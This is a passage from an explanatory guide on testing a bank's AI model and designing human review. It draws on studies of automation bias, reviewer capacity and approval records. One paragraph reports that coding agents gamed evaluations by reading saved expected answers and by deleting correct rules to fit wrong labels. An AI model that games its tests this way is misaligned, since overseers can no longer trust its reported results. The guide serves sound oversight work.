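5. The specialist writes a few variants that nobody used while making the fix, and adds them to the suite.

Repetition matters because a model's answers vary. If the assistant made the demand in 30% of runs before the fix, and the fix did nothing, it would still pass a single retest 70% of the time, but it would pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time. The variants in step 5 help catch a fix that works only for the word "shop."

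hamel.dev warns that a 100% pass rate may mean the tests are too easy. The bank should still require every severe failure in the suite to pass before a release, and add harder cases to find new weaknesses. Because the suite is full of difficult cases, its pass rate doesn't estimate how often real customers get a bad answer.

A new version of a check can also run beside the old one without affecting customers. *Persona Guardrail* uses disagreements between the two to find examples worth reading, but cautions that neither the disagreement rate nor the block rate is an error rate. Both versions may be wrong even when they agree, so someone still has to label a sample.

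The test suite needs an owner. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a plan to feed reviewers' decisions back into the test data, but nobody built that part. The owner should keep the expected answers where the assistant and any coding agent working on it can't read them. In Wahi's study, agents scored 100% on a set of 47 contracts when they had access to saved answers and 68% when they didn't. Wahi now includes a case that no honest attempt can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

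The expected answers can also be wrong or out of date. In Wahi's study, the software deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to improve its score against wrong labels. When one of the bank's tests fails, the specialist should check the expected answer against the current policy before anyone changes the assistant.

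## Making human review work

The bank's cost comparison assumed that a reviewer recognizes 70% of the failures they see. Recent experiments suggest that many reviewers do much worse. The bank can help reviewers recognize more failures by showing them the right information and not sending them more cases than they can read.

### Four kinds of review

| Kind of review | Example at the bank | What the reviewer must see | What the reviewer may change | What the record must contain |
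|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Specialist approves a case for a stolen card reported late | Customer's own words, payment details, what approval will do and whether anyone can undo it | Approve, edit or reject the case | Exact details approved, evidence shown, policy version, reviewer, time |
| Review of a flagged output | Software is about to refuse a case because the report looks late | Whole conversation, reason for the flag, current policy, statement dates | Release, correct or replace the answer, or open the case | Whether the flag was right, the failure mode, the final text |
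| Random sampling afterwards | Specialist reads 50 random conversations a week | Full trace and the case system's entry, with the checks' verdicts hidden at first | Nothing already sent, but the specialist can contact the customer or open a case | Verdict, and how the software drew the sample |
| User appeal | Customer taps "Ask a person to check this" | Customer's objection, the original trace, any earlier decision | Reverse the outcome and correct the bank's records | New decision and reason, time taken, what the bank told the customer |

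According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have converged on a design for human approval in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers one version in which the user can only confirm the action and another in which the user can also change its details. The bank's specialist needs the second version, because a late report of a stolen card may be valid but list the wrong payments.

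The approval screen should describe the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The bank's screen should therefore read "Open a fraud case for the $64 payment on June 3" instead of showing the tool call.

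A vague record can make an approval useless. As *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out, a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved. In the paper's design, the agent never holds the password or key needed for the action. A separate program holds it and acts only if the approval record matches the exact item, the policy version and the steps the application took. If the assistant changed the payment number after the specialist approved the case, the program wouldn't open the case. The design can't check whether the specialist was right to approve.

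Reviewers of flagged outputs need to see the customer's messages as well as the assistant's answer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal drafting, notes that a reviewer can check a misquoted source against the record, but that nothing in a draft shows what it leaves out. A reviewer who sees only the assistant's pleasant reply about store returns cannot know that the customer wrote, "I never bought this."

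Reviewing a random sample of conversations can reveal failures that no check covers, if the sample includes conversations that passed every check. Appeals can also reveal these failures, because a customer who asked for a case knows when she didn't get one. But a customer who believes a wrong deadline has no reason to appeal, so the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide each appeal. The record should also include the time of the customer's message, because the message may count as a notice of error under Regulation E.

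### An experiment with a human checkpoint

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) compared a human checkpoint with a prompt rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten synthetic résumés for each of two job descriptions, three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 180 runs. The baseline used an ordinary prompt. The second condition added strict instructions not to invent facts or strengthen existing claims. The third used the baseline prompt, and a person then corrected each résumé against a list of the candidate's real claims. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, then checked the résumés for fabrications.

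| Condition | Outputs with at least one fabrication | Average fabrications per output |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Prompt rule | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Human checkpoint | 75.0% | 2.82 |

The prompt rule left far fewer fabrications per output than the person did. However, the gap between 50.0% and 75.0% was not statistically significant when Takano compared results for each pair of résumé and job description. Both safeguards kept more than 99% of the candidates' real claims.

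The reviewer caught some kinds of fabrication much more reliably than others:

| Type of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Listed skill or credential that the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered claim, such as a bigger role | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifier, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
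| New unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

Takano argues that the checkpoint guarantees against invented identities in a way that no prompt did. The paper's results don't support this, because the 60 outputs under the prompt rule contained no invented identities either. The reviewer's six catches out of six are also too few to establish a guarantee. By the formula for a run of trials without a failure, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

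There is somewhat better evidence that the human reviewer caught false claims about job requirements. Each job description included a requirement that the candidate didn't meet. Before review, 47% of the résumés claimed the candidate met it. Afterwards 2% did, compared with 5% under the prompt rule. The reviewer's instructions ended with a check of these requirements, which probably helped. The bank could likewise have its reviewers finish by checking the facts that the dispute specialist listed as required.

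All of these results come from one reviewer, Takano, and someone else might do better or worse. Takano had a fixed checking order, the list of true claims, and sessions limited to about two and a half hours, which is more support than many workplaces would offer. Even so, Takano confirmed one résumé without editing it and added a fabrication to another that had none.

Takano recommends using both safeguards but did not test the combination. If a reviewer removed about 55% of the fabrications that remained after the prompt rule was applied, roughly 0.4 per output would be left. This is only a guess, because a reviewer who rarely finds anything may read less carefully. Takano also estimates that the prompt rule would cut the reviewer's work by 86%, in line with the drop in fabrications, but the reviewer would still have to read every résumé in full.

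A newer model, Claude Fable 5, still fabricated something in 18 of 20 outputs, with an average of 4.65 fabrications per output. It invented no identities. This run used the ordinary prompt without a reviewer, so it did not test either safeguard with the newer model.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

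If the bank's reviewers also caught only a third of the failures, reviewing flagged answers about contacting the merchant would cost $1.64 per answer instead of $1.05. Blocking those answers automatically would still cost $0.50.

People may still be better than LLM judges at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, whereas the LLM judges they tested themselves were much worse at omissions. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

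Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later one was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Training doesn't eliminate the bias either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still did significantly worse than those who received sound ones.

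Other evidence is more encouraging. According to *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easier to notice than a plausible but wrong deadline. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded. However, a few subtle omissions, such as failing to escalate a patient's care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

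One trial found no sign of automation bias in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's assessment and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, which suggests the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. The comparison doesn't measure how often they would have noticed a wrong assessment, so it doesn't contradict the experiments with planted errors.

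### What the screen should show

Highlighting doubtful sentences seems to help. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, asked 12 people to answer quiz questions using AI answers and the source documents, with four versions of the screen:

| Screen | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One color for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
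| Separate colors for contradictions and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Separate colors and written explanations | 86.9% |

Adding any highlighting clearly helped, but the differences among the last three rows could be due to chance. Participants tended to rank the version with explanations most useful, even though the explanations did not improve their accuracy. With that version, they also opened the source documents less often, about 9 times per 20 questions to the assistant instead of 12. Some said the explanations let them answer immediately. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

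The highlights came from a detector that labeled 96.5% of sentences correctly, which is better than the bank should expect on real errors. In another test, Kamei and colleagues reversed some of the labels. Participants answered 78.6% of questions correctly where the labels were reversed and 90.0% where they weren't. The questions differed between the two groups, so the reversed labels may not account for the whole gap.

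Highlighting the facts that support an answer can make reviewers more likely to accept it when it is wrong. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers were right, with or without highlights on the supporting facts. The highlights reduced the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised accuracy on correct answers from 78.8% to 84.5% but lowered it on wrong answers from 72.2% to 54.8%.

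A bank that measured only overall accuracy would think these highlights helped. About 14% of its flagged answers contain real failures, so at the students' rates, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 80%. But reviewers would let through 45% of the bad answers instead of 28%. The bank should measure separately how often reviewers approve bad answers and how often they reject good ones, and it should highlight what may be wrong.

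A rating can also make reviewers more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six medical cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. The comparison group saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on the average rating from three different models. The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

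Making people stop and think is less reliable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider "what if" a step changed, and others did both. None of these exercises significantly reduced how often people accepted faulty drafts, compared with no exercise. The researchers say the questions about assumptions worked best, but these beat only the "what if" questions, and in one statistical model they were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions at all. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful.

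A draft can also influence a reviewer who is trying to improve it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), an AI description of an image placed a circle around the wrong part of a neuron, and only 2 of 15 editors changed that wording. So when a customer reports a stolen card late, the bank's specialist should write down the relevant dates before opening the assistant's summary.

For most other reviews, the screen could place the assistant's sentence beside the matching policy sentence and highlight the differences. If the answer gives "60 days" and the policy gives "60 days from the date of the statement," the missing words would stand out. Takano recommends this kind of display for dropped qualifiers but did not test it. Kamei and colleagues' results suggest it is worth trying, and the bank can test it with planted errors before giving it to every reviewer.

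### How many reviewers the bank needs

Suppose the assistant becomes much busier and handles 20,000 conversations a day, with one answer in each. If the bank's checks flag 5.75% of them, as in the earlier cost comparison, and a person reads every flagged answer, the daily work is:

20,000 × 0.0575 = 1,150 reviews

1,150 × 4 minutes ≈ 77 hours

77 hours ÷ 6 working hours per person ≈ 13 people

Four minutes per review is an assumption that the bank should replace with its own measurements. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, the bank would need 15 people. If it reviews answers every day and each person works five days a week, it would need 18 employees even at four minutes per review, before allowing for vacations.

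Thirteen people can complete 1,170 reviews a day, only 20 more than arrive on average. If one is sick, 70 cases wait until the next day. If only ten people work, they complete 900 reviews and leave 250. After 20 such days, the backlog is 5,000 cases, more than five days' work for ten people. Customers may have no investigation and no credit while their cases wait.

The ten reviewers might instead clear the queue by spending 3.1 minutes on each case, but they would then have less time to check the policy and account records. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured a similar effect with an AI reviewer that could look up a limited number of facts. The AI reviewer caught 32% of planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may not follow the same curve, but checking nine facts still takes them longer than checking three.

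*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can lead reviewers to respond by reflex long before a specific failure gets through. A manager who watches only the length of the review queue will miss this problem.

Sending a tired reviewer more cases could even make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases and then becomes less reliable with each additional one:

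reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (cases reviewed − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is right half the time at the 50th case and only 20% of the time from the 65th onward. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent proposed and a language model scored for risk. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received all 125, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64%. These results depend on the formula, which Turan assumed and did not fit to real people. They don't establish how many cases the bank's reviewers can handle, but they give the bank a good reason to measure it.

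The team should decide in advance what happens when the queue is too long. Reviewers should take the most severe cases first, then those closest to a legal deadline. If nobody reviews a flagged answer in time, the application should fail closed, as it does when the merchant judge breaks.

Better checks can reduce the workload more than faster reviewers can. If the team lowered the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% without losing recall, the bank would get 556 flags a day and could manage with seven reviewers.

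### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

To find out how many failures its reviewers catch, the bank can plant cases with known answers in the queue, much as Biro and colleagues did with their four faulty drafts:

1. The dispute specialist takes confirmed failures from the inventory and changes the names, amounts and dates.
2. A second expert labels each case independently, and the team discards any on which the two experts still disagree after discussing it.
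3. Software mixes the cases into the normal queue, along with some good answers that a check wrongly flagged.
4. Reviewers know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones they are.
5. Software records their decisions and prevents them from affecting a real customer or account.

The second expert is necessary because people often disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged the same 60 tests of an LLM application and agreed on 83.3% of them, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.36).

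Suppose the bank plants 60 faulty answers in a month and the reviewers catch 42. Their recall is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. Reading the cases takes four hours of staff time. Sixty cases are enough to estimate the team's recall but not an individual's, since each of 13 reviewers would see only four or five.

The planted cases should include a known number of each type of failure. If most of them are invented fees, reviewers who catch those will have high overall recall even if they miss half of the dropped conditions. If recall is low for one type, the team should first change the screen or the instructions. The planted cases should also include good answers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a recall of 100%.

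Approval and editing rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of the AI-written notes unchanged, and the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. You can't tell from these figures alone whether the physician at 1.9% was careless or the one at 69.3% was fussy. A change in one person's rate during a shift is more informative, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue. It also suggests rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and not assigning review to anyone who benefits from an approval. At the bank, reviewers shouldn't earn a bonus for closing cases quickly.

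### When a rule can replace a reviewer

Suppose the bank has people review every flag from its merchant judge during the first months. The judge keeps flagging "The store may refund you faster, but you can open a dispute now," and reviewers keep approving the sentence. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe two ways to avoid reviewing the same sentence repeatedly.

One option is to reuse an earlier decision. The design allows this only if the same version of the policy applies, the relevant context matches, and the original reviewer's authorization meets the current requirements. Software then creates a new approval record that refers to the original decision. At the bank, the context would have to include the customer's question and the whole answer, because the approved sentence might mislead her if the next sentence told her to wait for the store's reply.

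The other is an automation rule, which covers cases that nobody has reviewed before. Before using one, the team must define which cases it covers, what the automatic checks test, which failures they don't test, and how to reverse the rule's effects. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't consider it enough for the rule to agree often with past reviewers.

They applied both methods to public records of past decisions and counted a disagreement whenever skipping the review would have led to a different decision from the one a person had made.

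| Type of decision | Records | Reviews avoided by reuse alone | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement among avoided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting code written by an AI agent | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Publishing a machine translation | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Accepting an AI writing suggestion | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | About 38% |

The code rule skipped review only for documentation changes, and reviewers had nearly always made the same decision as the rule. The translation rule skipped review of short passages from low-risk sources that passed checks of vocabulary, length and structure. Reviewers had made a different decision in about 63% of the additional reviews it avoided. The checks didn't test whether a translation read naturally or put its phrases in a sensible order. Some of the reviewers' edits may have been matters of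 taste, so 63% is not an error rate, but it is far too high to justify dropping review.

Reused translation decisions were also unreliable, differing from the person's actual decision about 32% of the time. The software reused a decision when the original passage and the two languages matched, but it didn't compare the surrounding text, which can affect a translation. All of these results come from old records, and the researchers haven't tested the design in a working approval system.

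A short trial would have revealed the problem with the translation rule. With a disagreement rate of 63%, a random sample of five skipped translations has a 99% chance of including at least one disagreement. The bank should run any new rule alongside its reviewers before replacing them with it.

A rule with rare errors needs a longer trial, and the result depends on what share of bad answers the reviewers catch. If 1% of the answers a rule would release are bad and reviewers catch every one, there is only a 5% chance that they will approve 300 in a row. If they catch only a third of the bad answers, as Biro's physicians did, the chance rises to 37%. The bank therefore has to measure its reviewers' recall with planted cases before it counts a long run of approvals as evidence for a rule.

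The bank could stop routinely reviewing the merchant judge's decisions if the trial goes well, because a wrong release can usually be reversed once someone notices it. The specialist should keep reading a random sample of the skipped cases to catch such errors. Software should send the cases back to reviewers whenever the policy, the assistant's model or the judge changes. Late reports of stolen cards should stay with the specialist, even after hundreds of correct decisions, because past decisions can't supply the missing facts about the next customer.
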